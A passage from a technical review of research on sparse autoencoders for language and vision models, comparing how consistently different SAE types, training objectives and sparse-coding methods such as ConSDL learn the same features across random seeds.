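When k increased from 32 to 80, the share of unstable features in the TopK SAEs rose from 5.3% to 11.8%, while the unexplained variance fell from 13.8% to 9.8%. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap at higher k on Pythia. Lim and colleagues found a drop between k = 64 and k = 128, but their last setting, k = 256, is hard to interpret because the dictionary collapsed.

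Gerasimov and colleagues argue that a lower k leaves less room for choices that depend on the seed. The two-feature example fits this argument, since it has one solution at k = 1 and many at k = 2. But in other rows of their table, JumpReLU's unstable share fell slightly, from 4.9% to 3.8%, as its active latents rose from 29 to 93. Having more active latents is therefore not enough to make runs disagree. TopK may be more sensitive to the number of active latents because it doesn't penalize extra ones.

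Very low values of k can also be harmful. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 40 features, eight of them active at a time. The SAEs recovered the true features best at k = 8. Recovery fell sharply at lower values, where latents have to merge features or leave some out, and more gently at higher values. Song and colleagues therefore recommend setting k somewhat above the true number of active features when that number is uncertain.

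Nobody knows the true number for a language model, so they propose training at several values of k and looking for the highest agreement. On Pythia 160M, agreement was highest at k = 20, the smallest value they tried. On Gemma 2 2B, it was highest at k = 80, although they also tried 20 and 40, so a smaller k doesn't always give higher agreement.

Choosing k by agreement would favour k = 32 in the GPT-2 table, even though it gives the worst reconstruction of the four TopK settings. Song and colleagues warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction can mean that k is too low and the runs have consistently found an incomplete set of features. Each value of k also defines a different problem, so the higher agreement at k = 32 doesn't show that training at k = 80 failed.

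### Why studies rank the activation functions differently

Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU and Gated SAEs agree more than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at matched sparsity. A Gated SAE determines whether a latent is active separately from how large its value is. Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They trained seven types of SAE on two models, chose the setting with the highest agreement for each type, and reported the mean matched cosine. Six of the types are shown here.

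| Type of SAE | Pythia 160M, layer 8 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| Gated | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.627 | 0.584 |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.474 | 0.572 |

The difference in measures can't explain the conflict. In the GPT-2 table, 81% of the features in the sparser ReLU SAEs reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. In an average pair of runs, then, at least 77% of latents must have had a match with a cosine of 0.7 or more. Those matches alone would bring the mean cosine to at least 0.54. Song and colleagues measured 0.474 on Pythia, so their ReLU SAEs agreed less.

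Dictionary width doesn't explain it either, since Gerasimov and colleagues and Song and colleagues both used 16,384 latents in their Pythia experiments. Width is also a doubtful explanation for the earlier reports of more than 90% agreement on GPT-2, which Paulo and Belrose attribute partly to smaller dictionaries. In one of the studies they cite, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs with 46,080 latents, of which about 26,000 stayed alive. Paulo and Belrose's own SAEs have 36 latents per activation dimension, or about 27,600 for GPT-2, so the two dictionaries were similar in size.

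The effect of width also varies between layers. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of unstable latents fell from 21.9% to 8.8% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% in layer 7 of Pythia 160M. The decline in agreement with width that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia therefore does not hold in general.

Dead latents are the most likely explanation. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had more dead latents than TopK, and that many matched pairs in the ReLU SAEs had a cosine near zero. If the live ReLU latents agreed as well as TopK's (a mean of 0.82) and the dead ones had matched cosines of around 0.1, nearly half of the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the mean down to 0.474. That is a lot, but about 44% of the latents died in the ReLU SAE of Braun and colleagues. In the GPT-2 table, by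 contrast, the sparser ReLU SAE had only about 50 unstable features, so it can't have contained many dead latents pointing in random directions. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents.

The two rankings may therefore reflect different causes of disagreement. When many ReLU latents die, optimization failure lowers their agreement. When nearly all of them stay alive, ReLU has higher agreement than TopK because the L1 penalty leaves fewer equally good dictionaries. This explanation would also fit JumpReLU's rise from near the bottom on Pythia to second place on Gemma, if fewer of its latents died on Gemma. However, Song and colleagues report only the final agreement scores for that model.

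They also didn't match sparsity in their comparison. TopK had 20 active latents in the selected Pythia setting and JumpReLU had a target of 40, while the ReLU setting is specified by its penalty strength, which doesn't directly fix the number of active latents. In the conference version of the work, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Song, Muhamed and colleagues ask researchers to report agreement alongside reconstruction and sparsity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also recommends reporting the share of dead latents. Having all four measurements would make the conflict much easier to settle.

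The high average for TopK on Pythia mostly comes from close matches. About 83% of its matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and 8% were below 0.34. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 explain the features in a sample of pairs from each group and rate how similar the two explanations in each pair were. The high-cosine pairs averaged 8.3 out of 10, and the low-cosine pairs averaged 1.7. TopK can therefore produce many features that recur across seeds in both meaning and direction, even if ReLU does better under other conditions.

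### Does theory favour TopK?

Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect TopK SAEs to agree. A dictionary satisfies the spark condition if no two different codes with at most k active latents give the same reconstruction, or equivalently, if any 2k decoder vectors are linearly independent. If two dictionaries satisfy this condition and both exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of inputs, they must contain the same directions.

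They prove that a TopK SAE satisfies the spark condition if its encoder recovers every sparse code from the decoder's output for that code. The encoder returns only one code for each vector, so if it recovers two sparse codes that decode to the same vector, those codes must be equal.

The proof is sound, but real SAEs are far from meeting its assumptions. The theorem uses a set of inputs whose size is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents from the dictionary. For the Pythia SAEs with k = 20, that is about 10¹³³ inputs. A smaller set might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

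The theorem's assumption of exact reconstruction matters even more. In the earlier example of three latents in a plane, any two decoder vectors are linearly independent, so the spark condition holds at k = 1, but every rotation of the dictionary reconstructs equally well. The TopK SAEs on GPT-2 left about 10% of the variance unexplained, so the theorem doesn't rule out ties of this kind.

The synthetic test in the same paper is closer to the ideal conditions. With 16 true features, three active at a time, TopK recovered the features with a mean cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU. But TopK had the correct k and number of latents, so the result shows that it can work very well when its constraint matches the data.

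### Matching the model's output instead of its activations

Braun and colleagues changed the SAE's training objective. Their ordinary ReLU SAEs are trained to reconstruct the activations at one layer. Their end-to-end SAEs are trained to minimize the change in GPT-2's output probabilities when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Both types have an L1 penalty.

The comparison used an end-to-end SAE and an ordinary SAE at layer 6, chosen so that both raised the model's prediction loss by about 0.14. The end-to-end SAE needed 27.5 active latents per token, compared with 69.4 for the ordinary one. However, its features differed greatly between seeds, while the ordinary SAE learned similar features each time.

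Braun and colleagues infer that many sets of features can produce the same output by taking different paths through the later layers. They then added a term to the training objective that encourages the activations in those layers to match the original ones. With this term, features were again similar across seeds, the SAE used 36.8 latents per token, and the prediction loss rose by only 0.125.

This comparison illustrates how the objective affects agreement. All three types of autoencoder used ReLU and L1, so the activation function can't explain the difference. Matching only the output leaves the intermediate activations unconstrained, and constraining them again restored agreement. The end-to-end objective could also be harder to optimize, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiple optima.

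### Penalizing large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, by Piotr Jedryszek and Oliver Crook, adds a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

where E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices. In their language model experiments, the decoder vectors always have length 1, so ‖D‖² is constant and the penalty only shrinks the encoder.

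They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, using three seeds at each of four values of k. The penalty raised the share of live features that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict matching test from less than 2% to about 35%. It also raised the share with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7 from less than 10% to about 50%.

At k = 40, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. If close to 2% of latents originally passed the strict test, the number passing rose from about 330 to about 590. Most of the rise in the percentage would then come from the smaller denominator.

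The penalty probably removes the less reproducible features first. A rarely active latent does little to reduce the reconstruction error, but the penalty applies to its encoder weights at every step. Song and colleagues found that rare features agree less across seeds, with a mean cosine of 0.51 for the rarest group in their TopK SAEs and 0.96 for the most common. Agreement among the remaining latents could therefore rise even if the penalty didn't change what any of them learned.

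The baseline is also suspiciously poor. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the same layer of the same model without a weight penalty, and at k = 64 about 64% of their latents had a match in both other seeds. Their dictionaries were half as wide, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The regularized SAEs agreed across seeds about as much as other researchers' SAEs had, or somewhat less.

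Part of the problem may be that Jedryszek and Crook define a live latent as one whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine of more than 0.1. With tied initialization, every latent starts with a cosine of 1, so one that never activated could still count as live. In the regularized SAEs, the penalty would shrink such a latent's encoder vector to zero, so it would be excluded. The comparison may therefore include dead latents only for the unregularized SAEs.

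Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they leave that comparison, the control the result most needs, to future work. They also report that regularized SAEs often do well on the trade-offs measured by SAEBench, but they don't compare agreement at equal reconstruction error. The experiment therefore shows that a weight penalty can isolate a more reproducible core, but not that it helps training find a better full-sized dictionary.

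The surviving features weren't clearly better for controlling the model. Adding a feature's decoder vector to the activations changed the generated text in the expected way in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. However, 115 of the 300 features trained with the penalty had no valid explanation and were left out. Counting their trials as failures would lower the 13.0% to 8.0%.

### Ordering the latents

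Another way to narrow the choice is to order the latents and require the first few to reconstruct the activation as well as possible without the rest. Gerasimov and colleagues describe one such method, from *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, by Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025). Gerasimov's group says it improves consistency by reducing the freedom to reorder latents, but gives no figures for agreement or reconstruction. Less reordering can't fully explain any improvement, because the usual measures of agreement match latents regardless of order before comparing them.

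Ordering can also fix the directions themselves. Suppose activations vary in a plane, with a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and an SAE has two latents that are always active and may be negative. Any two decoder vectors that aren't parallel can reconstruct the activations perfectly. Now require the first latent to do as well as it can alone. If its decoder vector is at an angle θ to the horizontal, its average error is

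5 − (4cos²θ + sin²θ) = 1 + 3sin²θ

which is lowest when it points horizontally. Its value is then the horizontal coordinate, so only the vertical part remains for the second latent. Apart from their signs, both directions are now fixed, and the full reconstruction is still perfect. But if the two variances were equal, the error would be the same at every angle and ordering wouldn't break the tie.

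Experiments with related objectives have had mixed results. HierarchicalTopK, which orders only the latents active on each input, reduced unstable features from 9.8% to 2.8% at k = 64, but explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876. Matryoshka SAEs come closer to a fixed order by dividing the dictionary into nested groups and training the smaller groups to reconstruct the activation on their own. In the comparison by Song and colleagues, adding this structure to BatchTopK lowered the mean cosine from 0.766 to 0.627 on Pythia and from 0.740 to 0.584 on Gemma. Ordering the groups does little to constrain the latents within each group, and the extra requirements may make training harder.

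Nelson and colleagues also failed to improve agreement with their penalty for keeping jointly active decoder vectors close to perpendicular, even though this constraint helps to guarantee a unique solution under ideal conditions. When they added it to AbsTopK on Pythia, the mean cosine fell from 0.873 to 0.858 and the error rose slightly, from 0.177 to 0.179. On DINOv2, the cosine fell from 0.862 to 0.846.

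### Reweighting the reconstruction error

The ordinary loss gives little weight to directions in which the activations vary only slightly. Unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, so Gerasimov and colleagues suspected that they lie in such directions. They tested this by training TopK SAEs with the loss

rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r

where r is the reconstruction error, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the weights from becoming too large. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary squared error. Setting it to 1 gives a regularized Mahalanobis loss, which is closely related to whitening, or rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.

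Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Ignoring λ, failing to reconstruct a direction at all adds its variance raised to the power 1 − α to the loss. Missing the first direction therefore adds 100 times as much as missing the second under the ordinary loss, 10 times as much at α = ½, and the same amount at α = 1. Two dictionaries that differ only in the second direction may have almost the same ordinary loss but clearly different values of the new one.

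Raising α reduced the share of unstable features but made explained variance substantially worse. This is unsurprising, because explained variance uses the ordinary squared error, which the SAE no longer minimizes. HierarchicalTopK also improved agreement but worsened reconstruction.

The result supports the idea that some disagreement comes from near-ties in directions that barely affect the ordinary loss. It doesn't show that the reweighted features are the right ones. The new weights could be an improvement if a researcher cares about small variations that strongly affect the model's output, but if those variations are mostly noise, the runs would just agree more on how to represent noise.

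### Moving a dictionary back to the old objective

As with aligned training, researchers could separate the effect of a more selective objective from that of better optimization by changing the objective back and continuing to train. For example, they could train several JumpReLU SAEs from independent seeds, continue training each as a TopK SAE with a similar number of active latents, and compare them with ordinary TopK runs of the same total length.

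If the transferred runs still agreed more than ordinary TopK runs and reached a lower TopK loss, ordinary TopK training had missed a better solution. If they agreed more but reached the same loss, JumpReLU had probably led them to one of several equally good solutions.

The same test would work for ReLU and would remove the effect of shrinkage from the comparison. A ReLU dictionary that explains 0.833 of the variance with its own latent values might explain much more after TopK training corrects those values. If it then matched the 0.892 of an ordinary TopK SAE and kept most of the ReLU dictionary's stable features, the apparent trade-off between agreement and reconstruction would be largely due to how ReLU computes latent values.

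## Replacing the encoder with sparse coding for each input

An ordinary SAE computes its latents' values with one matrix multiplication and an activation function. An older method, sparse coding, takes the dictionary as given and searches for the best few coefficients separately for each input. The search is much slower but finds better coefficients. Researchers call the difference in quality the amortization gap, because an SAE amortizes the search, spreading its computation over all inputs by training a single encoder. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), closing the gap completely requires an encoder that is expressive enough and well enough trained to find an optimal sparse code for each activation.

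The gap matters for agreement between seeds because training uses the coefficients to update the dictionary, so wrong coefficients can make even a correct dictionary worse.

### How bad coefficients move a good dictionary

Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and an SAE has learned both as its decoder vectors and its encoder vectors. An input containing one unit of each feature is (1.6, 0.8). The encoder gives both latents the value 1.6 instead of 1, because each also responds to the other's feature. The output is then (2.56, 1.28), which overshoots the input by (0.96, 0.48). Gradient descent moves each active decoder vector against that overshoot. After rescaling to length 1, the vectors have rotated away from each other and the true features. Solving for the coefficients would have given 1 and 1, so there would have been no error and the decoder vectors would have stayed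 the same.

A trained encoder can correct this case. The encoder vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) each give 1 for their own feature and 0 for the other. But if the dictionary also contains (0, 1), the first encoder vector would have to be perpendicular to both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), which is impossible for a nonzero vector in the plane.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove the general version. When one feature is active alone, its latent must return that feature's value. When a second feature is also active, the first latent's value must stay the same, so its encoder vector has to be perpendicular to the second latent's decoder vector. If any two features can occur together, this holds for every pair, and the matrix of inner products between encoder and decoder vectors must be the identity, whose rank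 is the number of latents. But the matrix's rank can't exceed the dimension of the activation space, which is smaller than the number of latents, so no such encoder exists.

The theorem shows that one encoder pass can't recover every possible sparse code exactly, but the errors on typical inputs could still be small. O'Neill and colleagues therefore measured these errors on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time. When each method had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE on the codes and about 10% higher on the dictionary.

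Their results on GPT-2 were less clear. Sparse coding had a slightly higher reconstruction error than a ReLU SAE (0.070 against 0.061), but only about 19 coefficients per input were above a very small cut-off, compared with 36 active latents in the SAE. An SAE whose encoder had an extra hidden layer had both a lower error (0.055) and fewer active latents (31) than the ordinary one. At least some of the error in ordinary SAEs on real activations therefore seems to come from the simple encoder.

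### Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning

*Beyond SAEs*, by Jinho Choi and colleagues, removes the encoder from training. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), repeats four steps on each batch.

The first step finds the coefficients z for each input x, given the current dictionary D and bias d, by minimizing

½‖x − Dz − d‖² + λ Σ z_j,  with every z_j ≥ 0

ConSDL does this with FISTA, a standard algorithm that starts from zero and improves the coefficients over 30 or 50 rounds. Each round computes

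z ← max(0, y − ηDᵀ(Dy + d − x) − ηλ)

where y is a point slightly beyond the last estimate, in the direction the estimates have been moving, and η is a step size. The middle term reduces the reconstruction error. The last term subtracts a fixed amount from every coefficient, which sets the small ones to zero. Latents now compete to explain the input: once one has accounted for part of it, the others respond only to what remains.

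The second step corrects the shrinkage that the penalty causes. In the two-feature example, a penalty of λ = 0.16 would shrink the coefficients from 1 to 0.9. ConSDL keeps the same latents active and adjusts their coefficients for a few more rounds without the penalty, which moves them back toward 1.

The third step penalizes redundant decoder vectors. For each active latent, ConSDL finds the most similar decoder vector among those of the other latents active on the same input. If the cosine similarity s between the two vectors is above a margin μ, ConSDL adds a penalty, which in its simplest form is (s − μ)². It does not penalize similar vectors whose latents are never active together.

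In the fourth step, ConSDL treats the coefficients as constants and takes one gradient step on the dictionary and bias to reduce the reconstruction error plus a small multiple of the similarity penalty. It then rescales every decoder vector to length 1.

ConSDL chooses coefficients under one objective in its first step and improves the dictionary under another in its fourth. Because it doesn't minimize a single loss, explained variance is the basis for comparing it with SAEs.

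### Sixteen dictionaries with a known answer

Choi and colleagues first tested ConSDL on synthetic activations with 768 dimensions, built from 3,072, 6,144, 9,216 or 12,288 random directions. About 60 directions were active in each example. The directions were either all equally common or had frequencies proportional to 1/r^β, where r is a direction's frequency rank and β was 0.5, 0.7 or 1. In the most uneven case, with β = 1 and 12,288 directions, the six most common directions appear in every example and the rarest in about one in 2,000. Each learned dictionary had as many vectors as there were true directions.

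The table compares ConSDL with TopK in six of the 16 settings. Recovery is the mean cosine between learned and true directions after one-to-one matching, and agreement is the same measure between directions learned with different seeds.

| True directions | Frequencies | TopK recovery | TopK agreement | TopK explained variance | ConSDL recovery | ConSDL agreement | ConSDL explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
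| 3,072 | equal | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6,144 | equal | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 9,216 | equal | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 12,288 | equal | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 3,072 | β = 1 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 12,288 | β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

ConSDL's recovery was at least 0.92 in all 16 settings. TopK learned the smallest dictionary well when all directions were equally common, but with 12,288 directions its score was about the same as that of random vectors. ReLU's recovery stayed higher as the dictionary grew, and was 0.78 with 9,216 equally common directions, but uneven frequencies reduced it more. At β = 1, it was 0.33 even for the smallest dictionary.

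Uneven frequencies didn't always reduce recovery. With 12,288 directions, TopK's recovery rose from 0.18 to 0.36 as β went from 0 to 1, perhaps because the most common directions then appear often enough to learn, even when the rest can't be learned.

The comparison was reasonably fair to TopK on sparsity, since Choi and colleagues tried k = 60, 90 and 120 and reported the best result. But ConSDL used between 103 and 128 active latents at β = 1, well above the true number. Training length is a bigger concern, because each method made only five passes over a million examples, whereas SAEs on language models usually train on hundreds of millions of tokens or more. TopK might have recovered far more of the dictionary with longer training, though ConSDL recovered nearly all of it with the same amount.

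Loss and agreement improved together here, as we would expect if poor optimization caused the disagreement. But like the five-round encoder of Nelson and colleagues, ConSDL can compute codes that an ordinary SAE can't, so the comparison doesn't show that TopK training missed a better solution to its own problem. The ReLU result hints that it did. With 9,216 equally common directions, the ReLU SAE explained 0.44 of the variance with 63 active latents, despite shrinkage, while the TopK SAE explained 0.41 with 60. A TopK SAE with the ReLU SAE's weights would probably have done at least as well as the one that training produced.

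A direct test would start a TopK SAE from the true dictionary and continue training. If the SAE stayed near that dictionary, with a lower loss than ordinary TopK training reaches, then ordinary training would have failed to find the best solution. If it drifted away and the loss fell, the true dictionary would not be the best one for a single-pass encoder, and better optimization of an SAE wouldn't lead to it.

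### Solving for the coefficients after training

Sparse coding could help by giving better coefficients after training or by producing a better dictionary during training. To separate these effects, Choi and colleagues kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs fixed and replaced the encoder's output with the result of 50 rounds of FISTA. The results for TopK with equally common directions are the easiest to interpret, because the number of active latents stayed at 60.

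| True directions | Recovery of the dictionary | Correlation with true coefficients: encoder | Correlation: FISTA | Explained variance: encoder | Explained variance: FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 | 0.812 | 0.920 |
| 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 | 0.646 | 0.699 |
| 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.400 | 0.423 |

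With the smallest dictionary, solving for the coefficients instead of using the encoder reduced the unexplained variance from 18.8% to 8.0%, so the encoder was responsible for more than half of the remaining error. With the two largest dictionaries, it made almost no difference. Solving for the coefficients also doesn't correct wrong features in the dictionary.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion from separate synthetic experiments in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. Running FISTA with an SAE's dictionary did not close the gap to the correct codes, but running it with the true dictionary recovered them almost perfectly at every scale they tried, so the problem was in learning the dictionary. They also distinguish identifiability of the codes from identifiability of the dictionary, since a known dictionary can determine the codes uniquely even if the data don't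 determine the dictionary.

Sparse coding during training doesn't guarantee a good dictionary either. An earlier method by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, which also alternates between FISTA and dictionary updates, learned better dictionaries than SAEs at small scale but failed as the number of latents grew. The same happened with MP-SAE, a baseline in *Beyond SAEs* that picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. With equally common directions, its recovery was 0.99 for 6,144 directions and 0.17 for 9,216. Better coefficients can improve the dictionary, but a bad enough dictionary also produces bad coefficients, and training can get stuck in that loop.

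### Thirty-six settings on real models

Choi and colleagues then compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two language models, GPT-2 and Pythia 160M. They used dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents and aimed for 32, 64 or 128 active latents, for a total of 36 settings with three seeds each. The seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, so this test is stricter than those in studies that used the same data order for every run.

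On average, matched decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and the coefficients of matched latents had a correlation of 0.78. The first score was 1.9% above the strongest baseline, MP-SAE (0.82), and the second was 13.3% above the strongest baseline, TopK (0.69). No baseline did well on both measures; MP-SAE, for example, had a coefficient correlation of only 0.49.

Most of the improvement came from the vision models. On Pythia, ConSDL performed about as well as the best baseline SAE, with 0.8% lower decoder similarity and 1.1% higher coefficient correlation. The ReLU SAE had higher decoder similarity than ConSDL in six of the nine Pythia settings.

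Choi and colleagues also selected ConSDL's settings partly by the measure they report. Among settings that came within 15% of the target sparsity, they chose the one with the highest product of decoder similarity and the share of latents that were neither dead nor duplicated. They did the same for ReLU, but not for TopK, which fixes its sparsity directly. In the one configuration where they varied ConSDL's settings, several others beat the best baseline too, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

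With 12,288 latents on Pythia, sparse coding took about ten times as long per token to train as TopK, and computing the coefficients afterwards took 22 times as long. TopK's agreement also rises with longer training, so a TopK SAE trained for ten times as long would be a useful comparison, but *Beyond SAEs* doesn't include one.

### Agreement from duplicate vectors

Duplicate features can raise the agreement score between two dictionaries. Suppose two runs have 100 latents each, of which 50 match perfectly and 50 have a cosine of 0.2 with their partners. The average cosine is 0.6. If 40 of the poorly matched latents in each run become copies of the well-matched ones, and both runs copy the same features, the average rises to 0.92. The runs still share only 50 distinct features, and each dictionary now covers less of the data.

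This happened when Choi and colleagues removed parts of their method. They tested four versions with 12,288 latents, roughly 128 of them active, and adjusted λ for each to keep the sparsity similar. They counted a vector as a duplicate if it belonged to a group in which every pair had a cosine similarity above a threshold, and averaged the counts over thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9.

| Version | CLIP decoder similarity | CLIP duplicates | Pythia decoder similarity | Pythia duplicates | Pythia dead latents |
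|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding only | 0.84 | 9,270 | 0.29 | 2,144 | 9,767 |
| With refitting | 0.85 | 5,564 | 0.84 | 3,191 | 0 |
| With the similarity penalty | 0.70 | 56 | 0.30 | 239 | 8,652 |
| With both | 0.78 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

With sparse coding alone, the dictionaries for CLIP appeared to agree very well across seeds, but three-quarters of their vectors were duplicates. On Pythia, most of the dictionary was dead, and it explained only 0.69 of the variance. Refitting the coefficients fixed both problems on Pythia, raising explained variance to 0.92, which suggests that shrunken coefficients had harmed training.

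The full method scored lower on decoder similarity than the version with refitting alone. When Choi and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the refitting-only version at a threshold of 0.6, its similarity fell from 0.85 to 0.78 on CLIP and from 0.84 to 0.79 on Pythia. The full method also scored 0.78 on CLIP, so the similarity penalty didn't make distinct features agree more there. But the full method averaged about the same similarity over all 12,288 vectors, rather than the roughly 7,250 left after removing duplicates, so its runs shared more features in total.

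Duplicates also affect the main comparison. MP-SAE's similarity of 0.86 in the largest Pythia dictionaries came with about 4,800 duplicates, or 39% of the vectors, so ConSDL's advantage is probably larger than its 1.9% overall lead. ReLU had up to 1,369 duplicates on Pythia, whereas TopK never had more than 121. This may explain some, but far from all, of ReLU's higher agreement on language models.

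Decoder agreement and recovery had a correlation of 0.90 across the synthetic experiments, but agreement can still be a poor guide to recovery. With 6,144 directions and β = 0.7, MP-SAE's agreement was 0.64 and its recovery only 0.25, so the runs had partly agreed on the wrong dictionary. Duplicates may also help to explain this gap, as MP-SAE had about 1,500 of them in that setting.

Latents can also agree across seeds when their cosine is only moderate. One ConSDL latent on Pythia responded to sentence-ending punctuation and the token before it. Its matches in the other two seeds were most active on the same kind of text, but their cosines were 0.65 and 0.79, so the first would have counted as missing under the usual 0.7 threshold.

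### Lower loss or a more repeatable solution?

On real activations, different seeds reached the same reconstruction quality with very different dictionaries. On CLIP with 12,288 latents and 32 active, all three TopK runs explained 0.94 of the variance, but their matched vectors had a mean cosine of only 0.48. Matryoshka SAEs with 128 active latents explained 0.95 of the variance with a mean cosine of 0.27. Equal losses alone don't distinguish between the two hypotheses, but ConSDL might have revealed a better solution by reaching a lower error.

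On real activations, ConSDL explained less variance than TopK in 27 of the 36 settings, the same amount in seven, and more in two, both times with slightly more active latents. The widest gap was on Pythia with 3,072 latents and about 128 active, where ConSDL explained 0.86 of the variance and TopK 0.95. The next table shows the results for 12,288 latents and a target of 64 active ones.

| Model | TopK explained variance | TopK decoder similarity | ConSDL explained variance | ConSDL decoder similarity |
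|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| DINOv2 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Agreement rose in all four models while reconstruction got slightly worse. This favours the explanation that there are multiple optima, or at least near-ties, and that ConSDL's penalties and inference procedure lead the runs to a more repeatable solution. The worse reconstruction is more surprising because ConSDL searches for each input's coefficients separately, which should give it an advantage in reconstruction. By contrast, on the synthetic data, where a single correct dictionary existed, the same procedure improved both reconstruction and agreement.

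The evidence isn't conclusive, because Choi and colleagues selected ConSDL's settings for agreement and may have passed over others with better reconstruction. The L1 penalty might also produce a worse set of active latents than TopK does, even when the dictionary is better. Running FISTA on the trained TopK dictionaries would help separate the effect of dictionary quality from the effect of coefficient quality, but Choi and colleagues report that test only for synthetic data.

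With 3,072 latents and 32 active on GPT-2, MP-SAE reconstructed the activations better than TopK, explaining 0.98 of the variance compared with 0.89. Its decoder similarity was slightly higher (0.87 against 0.83), though 17% of its vectors were duplicates. Its coefficient correlation was lower (0.64 against 0.79), so the lower error didn't make the runs agree on when their latents should be active. Some of the difference in explained variance may come from a few extreme inputs, since the first token of a text often has an unusually large activation in language models.

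### Why agreement is lower on real activations

ConSDL's decoder similarity between seeds was at least 0.91 in every synthetic setting but averaged 0.84 on real activations, and was as low as 0.64 on CLIP with 12,288 latents and 32 active. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may contain more concepts than the synthetic data, that the frequencies of those concepts may be more uneven, and that the activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions at all. Some concepts may instead lie on curved surfaces, as Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found for colours.

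Uneven frequencies look like the weakest of these explanations, at least on their own, because agreement stayed above 0.9 even at β = 1. The number of concepts is harder to judge because the synthetic dictionaries always had exactly the right number of latents, which nobody can guarantee for a real model. Spare latents lowered agreement in Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments. Repeating the ConSDL experiments with too many or too few latents would show whether ConSDL has the same weakness.

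If the third explanation is right, better training may not make autoencoders with different seeds agree, because solving for the coefficients more accurately doesn't favour one way of covering a curved surface over another.

The seeds may also disagree because the learning rate stayed constant after a short warmup. Without decay, the weights could have kept moving until training ended, and differently for each seed because each saw the data in a different order. A dictionary that reconstructs synthetic activations almost perfectly leaves little error to cause this movement, but on real activations some error always remains.

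## Combining several runs

Sparse coding and the methods described before it are meant to improve each run separately. Researchers can also train several SAEs in the usual way and combine their features. Among the nine Pythia SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared, about 35% of latents had no counterpart in any other run, so a single run misses some features that other runs find. If optimization failure causes these gaps, and different runs miss different parts of the best solution, a combined dictionary should reach a lower loss than any single run at the same size and sparsity.

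### Averaging the outputs of several SAEs

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tested two ways of combining SAEs into an ensemble. The first, naive bagging, averages the reconstructions of J SAEs trained from different starting weights. Ordinary bagging also trains each model on its own random sample of the data. Gadgil and colleagues skipped that step to isolate the effect of the starting weights, and because resampling such large datasets would take too much memory and storage.

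Each reconstruction is a weighted sum of decoder vectors, so the average is one too. Leaving out the biases, it is

(1/J)(D₁z₁ + … + D_J z_J) = [D₁ … D_J] · (z₁/J, …, z_J/J)

The right-hand side is the output of one large dictionary that contains every decoder vector from every run, with each latent's value divided by J. Averaging the reconstructions is therefore the same as concatenating the dictionaries. It doesn't merge similar features or remove bad ones.

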